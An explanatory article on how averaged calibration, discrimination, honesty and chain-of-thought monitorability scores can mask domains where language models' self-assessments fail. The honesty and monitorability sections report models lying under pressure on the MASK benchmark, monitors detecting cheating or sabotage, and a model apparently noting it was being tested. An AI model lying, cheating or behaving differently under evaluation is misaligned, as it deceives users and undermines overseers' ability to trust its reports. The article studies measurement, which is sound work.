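# How average trustworthiness scores for AI models can hide domains where self-assessment fails

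## What do scores for calibration, honesty and monitorability measure?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can report on their own work, and some automated systems act on those reports. For example, a system might accept answers when the model reports at least 90% confidence and send the rest to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction. It saves people from checking answers unnecessarily, provided that the model tends to report low confidence when it is wrong.

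In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), the tested agent's answers were 81% accurate overall. With a cut-off at a confidence score of 0.53, the system accepted 62% of the answers, and 95% of those were correct. Out of every 100 answers, it therefore let through about 3 errors and sent about 38 answers to human reviewers, of which about 16 were wrong and 22 were right.

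A self-assessment is anything a model reports about its own work, such as its confidence in an answer, an admission that it doesn't know, or an account of what it did. Developers and researchers usually grade self-assessments with an aggregate score, a single number computed over all test items or averaged over all test sets. This score can be good even when self-assessments are unreliable in some domain, meaning a particular subject, language or kind of task. How that happens depends on what each score counts.

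### Where a confidence figure comes from

The obvious way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) showed a model the question and its own full answer, asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100, and divided the reply by 100. It also used a variant called P(True), in which the model judges whether the proposed answer is true or false, and the probability it assigns to "True" counts as its confidence.

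A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate. A researcher can therefore estimate the model's confidence from these probabilities without asking the model for it. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) averages the logarithm of the probabilities of the answer's tokens and describes the result as a measure of fluency, which makes it an indirect sign of correctness at best.

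A third approach is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. A model that gives the same answer in nine of ten runs gets a confidence of 0.9.

It is unclear which of these works best. Earlier comparisons of stated confidence and token probability contradict one another, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how the two are compared, even when the answers stay the same. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares three signals for one model on 50 graduate-level science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement between samples, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With only 50 questions, those differences could easily be due to chance. On 50 competition mathematics problems, the model got almost nothing right, but its confidence averaged 0.92 in the three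 cases where it gave a usable figure.

Stated confidence scores are also coarse. Cacioli cites a finding that more than 78% of stated scores on a 0–100 scale fall on three round values, so a 90% threshold can divide the answers in very few ways. The choice of signal can determine whether selective prediction is useful. The 62% coverage in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* came from a dedicated scoring component. When a language model judged the answers instead, the system could automate only 0.5% of the work at the same 95% accuracy.

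### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Many other definitions have since been derived from it. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) calls them a "jungle" and concludes that there seems to be no single right one. The paper puts "trustworthiness" in quotation marks throughout because calibration captures only part of what people mean by the word.

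For language models the usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. *EpiCaR* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

To compute expected calibration error, a researcher sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. For each bin $B_m$, the researcher finds the gap between the share of correct answers, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$. The score is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and a perfect score is zero. For example, if a fifth of all answers fall in a bin with average confidence 85%, and 70% of them are correct, that bin adds 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 to the score.

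*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can push its expected calibration error (ECE) toward zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. Cacioli illustrates this with two hypothetical models. Model A is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence gives no indication of which answers to doubt. Model B is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is worse, but users can identify every wrong answer by its lower confidence.

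What B has and A lacks is discrimination: how well confidence separates a model's correct answers from its errors. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct answer and one error at random, and bet that the correct one carries the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. With ties counted as half a win, and $s^+$ and $s^-$ for the confidence of the correct answer and of the error,

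$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5 the signal is reversed, so that higher confidence goes with more errors. Working the two imaginary models through both formulas, for 100 answers each, gives these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 80 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.16 |
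| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Answers accepted at a 90% threshold | 100 | 80 |
| Errors among the accepted answers | 10 | 0 |

For the arrangement that accepts answers at 90% confidence, A is useless and B is ideal, although A has better ECE and accuracy. The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared difference between each confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). B scores slightly better on it, at 0.074 against 0.090, because the Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

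AUROC, by contrast, misses poor calibration because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Adding the same amount to every score can worsen a model's calibration without changing its AUROC. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that poor calibration leads users to misinterpret confidence scores, whereas scores with no discrimination give them no information to interpret. AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, but only the highest-ranked answers matter to a system that requires 95% accuracy. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* reports methods whose coverage collapsed at high accuracy targets because a few errors were among their most confident answers, which AUROC did not reveal.

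A more accurate model does not necessarily discriminate better. Cacioli tested four open models of about 8 or 9 billion parameters on 5,000 trivia questions. The least accurate, Llama-3-8B-Base, was right 48% of the time and had the highest AUROC, 0.85. The most accurate, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, was right 63% of the time and had the lowest, 0.76. Four small models are a weak basis for generalising. These figures also correct earlier versions, in which automatic marking missed 53% of one model's correct answers, mostly because that model wrapped them in longer sentences. ECE and AUROC both require every answer to be marked right or wrong, so marking errors carry over into both scores.

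### Honesty

A model that gives a false answer may believe it or may know better. Tests of factual accuracy cannot distinguish these cases, yet developers have sometimes presented them as tests of honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure accuracy and honesty separately. It counts a model as inaccurate when its belief is false, and as lying when it makes a statement that contradicts its belief, with the intent that someone accept the statement as true. By these definitions, a model's honesty doesn't depend on whether its beliefs are true.

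Whether language models have beliefs is debatable, so the benchmark's working definition of a belief is the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive. Each of the 1,500 test items concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers first put the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some other goal. They then ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A second language model identifies the answer each response commits to, and a program compares the statement with the belief.

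The honesty score is one minus the share of items on which the model lies. Evasions and refusals do not count as lies, and neither do items on which the model shows no stable belief, so the score can overstate how often a model answers honestly. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, lied on 26.6% of items and so scores about 73%. That was the lowest lie rate among the ten models whose rates Ren and colleagues list. Yet no model in their comparison gave an explicitly honest answer more than 46% of the time, so Claude must have received credit on more than a quarter of the items without giving one.

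The 27 models tested are old by now, but the gap between their accuracy and honesty still matters. Accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Better scores on a factual test are therefore no evidence of greater honesty. The honesty measurement also has limits. Hand labelling agreed with the automated pipeline on 86.4% of 150 sampled cases, and the test covers only false statements, not deception by silence.

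### Monitorability

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. An overseer, usually another AI model acting as a monitor, can inspect this text. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026), OpenAI's release of its tests, defines monitorability as whether a monitor can predict a property of interest in a model's behaviour from what it can see of the model's workings. The chain of thought is the main case, but OpenAI also tests monitors that see only actions.

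Monitorability is a weaker standard than faithfulness, which requires the written reasoning to match the computation inside the model. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model doing long multiplication that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4. The omission makes the reasoning less than fully faithful, but a monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. The two properties can also diverge in experiments. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to reason in fewer words. They measured faithfulness by how much the reasoning helped an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Faithfulness fell in 11 of 15 settings, but monitors could still mostly tell when a misleading cue had swayed an answer.

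OpenAI's suite has three types of test. An intervention test changes the input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must judge whether the change influenced the answer. A process test uses a problem with few valid solutions, and the monitor must say which steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor must judge something that a grader can establish independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

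The summary score is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) states as a plain product:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \mathrm{TPR} \times \mathrm{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without the behaviour that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, and scores 0. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25 on average, the highest average score possible by guessing.

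*CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post, explains why OpenAI preferred g-mean² to the more familiar F1 score, which depends on how often the model misbehaves. A monitor with a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.9 has a g-mean² of 0.72 however often the model misbehaves. Its F1 is 0.84 if half of all cases involve misbehaviour, but 0.14 if one in a hundred does.

Intervention tests need a correction for answers the model would have given anyway. If a model picks a certain answer 20% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with it, the hint accounts for only 60 of those 80 points, and nobody can tell which individual answers it caused. OpenAI adjusts the true positive rate for the share of answers attributable to the hint. When hints have little effect, noise dominates the results, so Guan and colleagues withhold a result if fewer than 10% of the problems show a positive effect. They adopted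 a stricter filter after tracing an apparent fall in one monitorability score during a training run to this noise.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use "monitorability" for a different measurement. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, they have a language model rate each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning the answer needed). They include only correct answers to hard problems. All five models tested averaged above 95% of the maximum on both scales. These scores come from ordinary problem solving, where the model has no reason to conceal anything, so they are not comparable with a g-mean² for detecting sabotage.

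### Who acts on the scores

Developers weigh such scores when they decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial drop in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI released Astra anyway, citing other tests in which the model was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. Outside evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation Apollo Research, tested the model for misconduct such as sabotage and deception. Apollo cautioned that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence, because its reasoning often included statements that it was being tested. Automated systems use a model's confidence in each individual answer. In the content-moderation system of *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a model's decision stands if its estimated chance of being correct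 clears a threshold, and otherwise goes to a human reviewer. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) does the same with an AI judge, but sends doubtful cases to a stronger AI judge instead of a person.

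## How can a good average hide a signal that is absent or reversed?

An aggregate score can look good even when the confidence signal in some domain is absent, giving no information about which answers are correct, or reversed, with higher confidence in wrong answers. This can happen in four ways. Errors in opposite directions can cancel. A model that is more confident in the domains where it is more accurate can appear to know which individual answers are correct. A small domain can have little effect on the overall score. The mix of questions in the test can also differ from the mix users ask.

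### Opposite errors cancel

Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on each of 1,000 questions. Half are about geography, where it is right 95% of the time, and half are about tax law, where it is right 65% of the time. It gets 475 + 325 = 800 answers right, so its accuracy is 80% and its ECE is 0. But within each subject, its ECE is 0.15.

ECE averages confidence and accuracy over all the answers in a confidence bin before it takes the absolute difference, so 15 points of underconfidence in geography offset 15 points of overconfidence in tax law. A system that accepts answers at 80% confidence would accept all 1,000, including 175 wrong ones about tax law. Raising the threshold to 90% would send them all to reviewers, even though the geography answers are accurate enough to pass.

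Gaps can cancel only between answers in the same bin. If the model reported 85% for geography and 75% for tax law, the answers would fall in separate bins and the ECE would be 0.10. But models tend to report only a few round values, which puts answers from many subjects into the same bins.

Cancellation between domains can make calibration look better than it is, but never worse. If every domain uses the same bins, the pooled ECE is at most the average of the domains' ECEs, weighted by their numbers of answers. A high pooled ECE therefore means that at least one domain is badly calibrated, but any or all of the domains can be badly calibrated even when the pooled ECE is low.

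Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give a medical example. A calibrated classifier assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer, and 60% of them have it. Yet the group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. They call the resulting loss of information the grouping loss, and use a known result to split the Brier score into three parts:

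$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible loss}$$

In the geography and tax law example, the Brier score is 0.16. The calibration loss is 0, and the grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225, because each subject's accuracy is 0.15 away from the average for answers with that confidence. The remaining 0.1375 is the Brier score the model would get if it reported 95% for geography and 65% for tax law. The grouping loss of 0.0225 assumes that all questions within a subject are equally hard for the model. If they are not, the grouping loss is larger, so a calculation based on subject labels gives only a lower bound.

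Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out even when confidence varies from item to item. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, simulated a classifier whose confidence varied in this way and was too high in one cluster of data, too low in a second and correct in a third. In the overall plot of confidence against accuracy, the classifier looked close to calibrated.

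### Differences between domains pass for self-knowledge

AUROC, which measures discrimination, has a different weakness. Suppose a model takes a test with 500 questions in each of two subjects. In subject A, it gets 90% right and always reports 95% confidence. In subject B, it gets 50% right and always reports 60%. Within each subject, right and wrong answers have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the reported confidence gives no sign of which answers are wrong.

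Pooling the subjects gives 700 correct answers and 300 errors, and so 210,000 pairs of a correct answer with an error. They fall into four kinds:

| Correct answer from | Error from | Pairs | Share of pairs | AUROC for these pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 22,500 | 10.7% | 0.5 |
| B | B | 62,500 | 29.8% | 0.5 |
| A | B | 112,500 | 53.6% | 1 |
| B | A | 12,500 | 6.0% | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.74, the average of the last column weighted by the shares. More than half of the pairs compare a correct answer in the easy subject with an error in the hard one, and the model ranks all of these correctly only because it is more confident in the easy subject.

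The same calculation works for any number of domains. Let $P_i$ be the number of correct answers in domain $i$, $N_j$ the number of errors in domain $j$, and $P$ and $N$ the totals. If $A_{ij}$ is the AUROC for correct answers from $i$ against errors from $j$, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_i \sum_j \frac{P_i N_j}{P N}\, A_{ij}$$

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, published this decomposition for scores that predict outcomes such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, derived it again for credit and fraud models. The terms with $i = j$ measure discrimination within domains, and the other terms compare answers from different domains.

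Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, collects the terms into two:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\, \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs in which both answers come from the same domain. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.40, the within-subject value is 0.5, and the between-subject value is 0.9. For $K$ domains of equal size and accuracy, $\lambda$ is $1/K$, so it shrinks quickly as the number of domains grows. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, has 57 subjects. If they were equally large and equally hard, fewer than 2% of the comparisons would be within a subject.

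The effect is strongest when a researcher samples several attempts at each question, so that each question forms its own group. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* examines claims that a model's internal activity reveals early on whether an attempt will succeed. Bulut closely reconstructed one such result, which used a small classifier to predict success from the model's internal state after the first four tokens. The classifier's AUROC was 0.849 when attempts at all problems were pooled, but 0.496, or chance, among attempts at the same problem. It was apparently detecting the difficulty of the problem. On 192,000 answers by DeepSeek-R1, a measure of difficulty that ignored the reasoning scored 0.873.

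Some signals carry information about the individual attempt, but pooling attempts across questions exaggerates how much. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that a confidence signal computed from token scores has an AUROC of 0.583 between attempts at the same question and 0.801 between attempts at different questions. The pooled AUROC is 0.799, close to the second figure, because about 99% of the pairs involve different questions.

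Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained a classifier to predict whether Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, would answer a question correctly. The classifier's only input was a small text encoder's output for the question, with no access to Llama's internal states or answers. Its AUROC was 0.83 on a set of factual questions called ParaRel, but fell to 0.58 when the researchers split the data so that no domain appeared in both training and testing. The AUROC of Llama's own token confidence also fell, from 0.71 to 0.60.

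The second fall is harder to interpret because the new split also changed the test questions. There is also some evidence of real self-knowledge. When Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word, the AUROC of its confidence was 0.69 on the original split and 0.73 on the new one.

A model's confidence can be useful even if it only reflects the subject, because it shows which subjects the model is bad at. In the example, a threshold of 90% accepts every answer in subject A and none in B, which cuts the error rate from 30% to 10%. However, an operator could do the same with a list of the model's accuracy in each subject, without asking the model for its confidence. The threshold also doesn't help find the 50 errors in subject A. For anyone who uses the model only for subject A, the relevant AUROC is 0.5.

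Pooling can also hide a good signal. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs a score that ranks every correct answer above every error within each group, but also ranks all answers in one group above all answers in the next, whether or not they are correct. With $K$ equally large groups and half of the answers correct in each, the pooled AUROC is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2K}$. For ten groups, the pooled AUROC is 0.55, although the AUROC within each group is 1.

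Kallus and Zhou's main example lies between these extremes. They trained a risk score on data about US defendants. Its AUROC was similar within each group, at 0.74 among Black defendants and 0.70 among white ones, but comparisons across groups showed a larger gap. When a Black defendant who did not reoffend was paired with a white defendant who reoffended violently, the score ranked the Black defendant as safer 60% of the time. With the groups swapped, it ranked the white defendant as safer 81% of the time.

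### Small domains are diluted

Suppose a monitor that watches for misbehaviour scores 0.9 in nine test environments and 0.1 in a tenth. The average is 0.82, the same as if it scored 0.82 everywhere. With 39 good environments and one bad one, the average is 0.88. If the score is g-mean², random guessing can average 0.25, so the monitor does worse than guessing in the bad environment.

An average over test sets gives each set the same weight, but a pooled score weights domains by size, so a small domain has little influence however badly the model does on it. If a model reports 90% confidence on 50 of 1,000 questions and gets only half of those 50 right, they add at most 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 to the pooled ECE.

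A domain's effect on pooled AUROC depends on its number of errors as well as its number of questions. For example, a model might get 270 of 900 questions wrong in a large domain and 5 of 100 wrong in a small one. Pairing each of the 725 correct answers with each of the 275 errors gives 199,375 pairs, of which only 95 × 5 = 475 fall within the small domain. The pooled AUROC therefore differs by only about 0.002 between a model whose confidence ranks all 475 pairs correctly and one whose confidence ranks them all in the wrong order. Comparisons with the large domain add somewhat more, but the small domain's five errors still appear in only 5 of every 275 pairs, or 1.8%.

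A domain where the model is usually right can have a useless confidence signal without visibly affecting the pooled score. These may be the domains where people have stopped checking. Because the model makes few errors in such a domain, its score there is also imprecise. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 models on six groups of MMLU subjects, usually with 250 questions per group. The median number of errors per model and group was 20, and 28 of the 198 combinations had fewer than ten. A pooled score is more precise because it combines domains, but it can hide a domain where the signal fails. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.71 overall but close to chance in natural science.

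### The test mix differs from the mix in use

Every aggregate score depends on the mix of domains in the test. The geography and tax law model has a perfect ECE only because the test has equal numbers of questions on each subject. If a tax adviser uses the model and 90% of the questions are about tax law, accuracy is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 65% = 68%. Its confidence is still 80%, so the ECE is now 0.12, even though the model hasn't changed.

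AUROC shifts in the same way. In the example with subjects A and B, the pooled value is 0.74 when each subject supplies half of the questions, 0.65 when A supplies 90%, and 0.5 when A supplies all of them.

The mix of tasks can also change which of two confidence methods looks better. Movahhedrad and colleagues reanalysed 11,019 saved answers from Stable LM 2 12B, an older open model, on four question-answering tasks, and compared 35 confidence methods in pairs. In 239 pairs, one method beat the other on all four tasks in the half of the data they held back for confirmation. In 66 of those pairs, the losing method came out ahead for some mix of the tasks.

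That result depends heavily on how the researchers mark answers. Of the 62 such reversals they found in the first half of the data, only 13 held up in the second half under all three ways of marking they tried. In a separate study of an image classifier, 15 of 18 comparisons had a winner across all four families of image distortion, and each winner stayed ahead for every possible mix of those families. So changing the mix can change a ranking, but it doesn't always.

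The mix may change because the model has improved. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) judge a verifier, a program that checks one requirement of a task, by how well it predicts success on the whole task. Suppose a verifier checks the arithmetic in solutions and never makes a mistake. Of 100 failed solutions, 80 contain wrong arithmetic and 20 have correct arithmetic but are based on a misreading of the question. The verifier scores every successful solution above the 80 and the same as the 20, so its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

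Now training removes most of the arithmetic errors, leaving 10 of them and 20 misreadings. The same flawless verifier's AUROC drops to 0.67. A developer who saw only the two scores might replace the verifier with a worse one.

### The likeness to Simpson's paradox

A pattern in a whole population can differ from the pattern in its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives Edward Simpson's 1951 example of a treatment that seems to have no effect, because 50% of patients recover with or without it. Yet 61% of men recover with treatment and 57% without it, and 44% of women recover with treatment and 40% without it. The overall rates hide these differences because most of the treated patients were women, who recovered less often than men with or without treatment.

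Confidence that reflects only the subject is an example of a special case George Udny Yule described in 1903, in which an association exists in the whole but in none of the parts. The encyclopedia gives the example that people who sleep in their clothes often wake up with a headache. Among people who drank the same amount, the association disappears, because drinking causes both. Similarly, in the AUROC example, the subject of a question affects both how confident the model is and how often it is right.

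The other mechanisms, cancellation and dilution, are less like Simpson's paradox. They are ordinary averaging, and an average always lies between the lowest and highest group values. The average of 0.82 lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and the net calibration gap of zero lies between 15 points too low and 15 points too high. These averages mislead only readers who assume they describe every domain. A pooled AUROC, by contrast, can lie outside the range of the domain scores, as 0.74 does when both domains score 0.5, because it includes comparisons between items from different domains.

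A confidence method can win in every task but lose overall, which only partly resembles Simpson's paradox. In Simpson's example, the treated and untreated patients differ in their share of women. The confidence methods that Movahhedrad and colleagues compare all score the same answers, so the mix of answers is the same for every method. The overall loss comes instead from comparisons between answers from different tasks.

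Simpson's reversal cannot occur if treatment is unrelated to sex, as in a large randomised trial. The equivalent condition for AUROC is that confidence has the same distribution in every domain. If it does, a signal that is absent within every domain is also absent in the pooled data. When Movahhedrad and colleagues adjusted each method's scores to have similar distributions in all four tasks, all 66 reversals disappeared. However, this adjustment can discard real information about which tasks are harder.

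### Absent and reversed signals

An AUROC of 0.5 and one of 0.3 both count as failures, but they call for different responses. Reversing the order of all confidence scores changes an AUROC of $a$ into $1 - a$, because each correct answer that ranked above an incorrect one now ranks below it, and vice versa, while ties remain ties. A signal at 0.3 is as informative as one at 0.7 if the user knows it is reversed. Reversing a signal at 0.5 leaves its AUROC at 0.5.

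Suppose a model answers 100 questions in one domain and gets 20 wrong. It reports high confidence on 50 answers, and the system accepts those. If the signal is absent, about 10 of the accepted answers are wrong, the same as if the system had picked at random. If the signal is reversed so that 16 of the 20 errors carry high confidence, the AUROC is 0.31 and nearly a third of the accepted answers are wrong. Reviewers then check the other 50 answers, which contain only 4 errors. If the system's designers knew about the reversal, they could have it accept those 50 instead and let through only 4 errors.

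Inverting a reversed signal only works if the reversal is stable and the system can recognise the domain. The same model may need different treatment for different inputs. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, found that signals based on agreement between sampled answers were reversed on audio questions. A simpler measure of how widely the answers were spread fixed that failure, but did no better than chance on questions that combined sound and images. Inverting the agreement signal everywhere to fix the audio questions would make it misleading wherever it already works.

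Small samples can produce apparent reversals by chance. In a domain with 230 correct answers and 20 errors, an uninformative signal will give an AUROC between about 0.37 and 0.63 in 95% of samples, so a measured value of 0.40 is weak evidence of a reversal. By contrast, Cacioli can be fairly sure that the signal is absent for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model from Google. Its overall AUROC was 0.498, and because it made many errors, the uncertainty interval in each domain was at most 0.06 wide.

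Mistakes in the analysis can also produce a reversal. An earlier version of *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* described DeepSeek-R1's confidence on another test as catastrophically inverted, but Cacioli withdrew the claim after finding a scoring error. Bulut points out a subtler error, which comes from estimating a problem's difficulty from a model's other attempts at it. If the model succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts, each successful attempt has 5 successes among the other nine, and each failed attempt has 6. The failed attempts always get the higher score, so the arithmetic alone produces an AUROC of 0 within the problem, which looks like a perfect reversal.

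Finally, a domain that seems to have no signal may contain a mix of useful and reversed signals. Suppose confidence has an AUROC of 0.8 on half of a domain's questions and 0.2 on the other half, with 50% accuracy and the same spread of confidence in both halves. The AUROC for the whole domain is then about 0.5. Signals can cancel within a domain just as they can between domains, so scoring each domain separately may still hide them.

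### When an average is a fair summary

An average is a fair summary if the domains have about the same score, allowing for the uncertainty in each one. If the scores differ, the average can still be useful for estimating totals. For example, a company can use an overall error rate to estimate how many errors to expect next month, provided that the test has the same mix of questions as its customers ask and that errors are about equally serious in every domain. But it can't use that rate to decide whether the system should answer questions about tax law.

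For AUROC, the right average depends on how the system will use confidence. If a single threshold or review queue covers all domains, the pooled AUROC is appropriate because it compares answers across domains. If the system ranks answers only within each domain, Movahhedrad and colleagues recommend averaging the domains' own AUROCs, which leaves out those comparisons. In the example with subjects A and B, that average is 0.5, while the pooled value is 0.74. Ghinassi and colleagues averaged the separate AUROCs for their four test sets because the pooled figure mixes discrimination within a test set with differences in difficulty between test sets. Such an average can still hide a bad domain, since one among ten lowers it by only a tenth of that domain's shortfall.

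Some scores are also easier than others to recalculate for a new mix of questions. As Sudjianto and Liu point out, the overall Brier score is exactly the average of the domains' Brier scores, weighted by the number of questions in each domain. An operator who knows the domain scores and the mix in use can therefore calculate the overall score. The overall ECE cannot be calculated from the domains' ECEs, because they omit the direction of each error, and a pooled AUROC depends on comparisons between domains as well as within them.

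## In which subjects does a model's confidence fail to track its errors?

The broadest comparison across subjects is *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, for which Cacioli tested 33 models in March and April 2026. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best in applied professional subjects, such as law and medicine, and worst in natural science and formal reasoning. On average, it did better than chance in all six groups of subjects. Some models came close to chance in at least one group, but most of them made too few errors for that result to be reliable.

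### The average over 33 models

Cacioli's six groups of 250 questions cover 56 of MMLU's 57 subjects. Cacioli prompted the model for a letter and then a confidence from 0 to 100, without asking it to reason first.

| Subject group | Mean AUROC | Models that did best here | Models that did worst here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
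| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

When Cacioli resampled the questions 500 times, the applied group ranked first every time. Formal reasoning ranked in the bottom two in 93% of resamples, and natural science in 92%. After correction for the 15 comparisons between groups, the applied group significantly beat every group except factual recall, and no other difference was significant. The ranking does not simply follow accuracy, since the models did worst on the applied questions (83% correct on average, against 92% in the humanities).

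The subjects are grouped for convenience. Those in the same group did not have more similar scores than those in different groups. When Cacioli ranked 47 subjects individually, applied subjects had an average rank of 19.6, natural science was almost level at 21.1, and formal reasoning was at 28.8. The applied subjects' lead over the other two groups combined was not significant (p = 0.18).

Part of the applied group's lead may therefore come from the pooling effect described in the previous section, because each group's AUROC includes comparisons between subjects such as medicine and law.

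### How far to trust one model's scores

The most striking case is still Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose overall AUROC is 0.712 but ranges from 0.889 in applied subjects to 0.485 in natural science. Its run stopped after 981 questions, and it made only 7 errors on 171 science questions. Cacioli gives a 95% interval of 0.470 to 0.497 for science and concludes that the gap between the two subject groups is not sampling noise.

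Seven errors are too few to justify an interval that narrow. The figures are consistent with all 7 errors and 159 of the 164 correct answers having the same top confidence, and the other 5 correct answers having less. Resampling those errors would always give errors with the same confidence, so the interval does not reflect the chance that another error would have a different one. One more error with lower confidence than any correct answer would raise the AUROC to about 0.55.

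The same narrow interval distorts one check on the group averages. When Cacioli weights each model's score by its precision, the natural science average drops from 0.662 to 0.534, probably because most of the weight goes to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the tiny Gemma 3 1B, which both score near chance and have very narrow intervals.

A low score is better evidence of a weak domain when the model made more errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano scored 0.539, 0.572 and 0.548 in formal reasoning, on 41, 64 and 132 errors. In applied subjects they scored 0.818, 0.742 and 0.633. GPT-5.4 nano was also at chance in social and moral subjects (0.486, on 100 errors), although it scored 0.748 in factual recall. The atlas contains 198 such scores, so a few would look bad by luck, but luck is a poor explanation for low formal reasoning scores in all three GPT-5.4 models.

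For most models the profile is much less certain. Cacioli split the questions at random into two halves and scored each half separately. The halves agreed well on overall AUROC, with a correlation of 0.868 across models, but barely agreed on the profile over six groups, with a correlation of about 0.16 for the median model. Correcting for the shorter test with the standard Spearman–Brown formula gives the full profile a reliability of about 0.27. By the same formula, a reliability of 0.8 would require nearly 11 times as many questions, or about 2,700 per group, and MMLU doesn't have that many for three of the six groups. Models may well have stable profiles, but this test is too short to measure them reliably.

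A repeat run of Zhipu's GLM-5 gives a sense of how noisy these scores are. The second run came three months after the first and used the same 598 questions and settings. 98.5% of the answers received the same mark in both runs, but AUROC rose from 0.576 to 0.702 in factual recall and from 0.609 to 0.757 in formal reasoning. The model made ten or fewer errors in each of those subjects in each run.

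### Missing values and a different way of asking

Version 1 of the atlas described GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as a distinct kind of failure. Its confidence seemed to vary more than any other model's while carrying almost no information about whether its answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.530 overall and a score below chance in natural science. But the cause was the program that extracted confidence figures from the responses. The program recorded 50 whenever it found no figure, which happened for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers.

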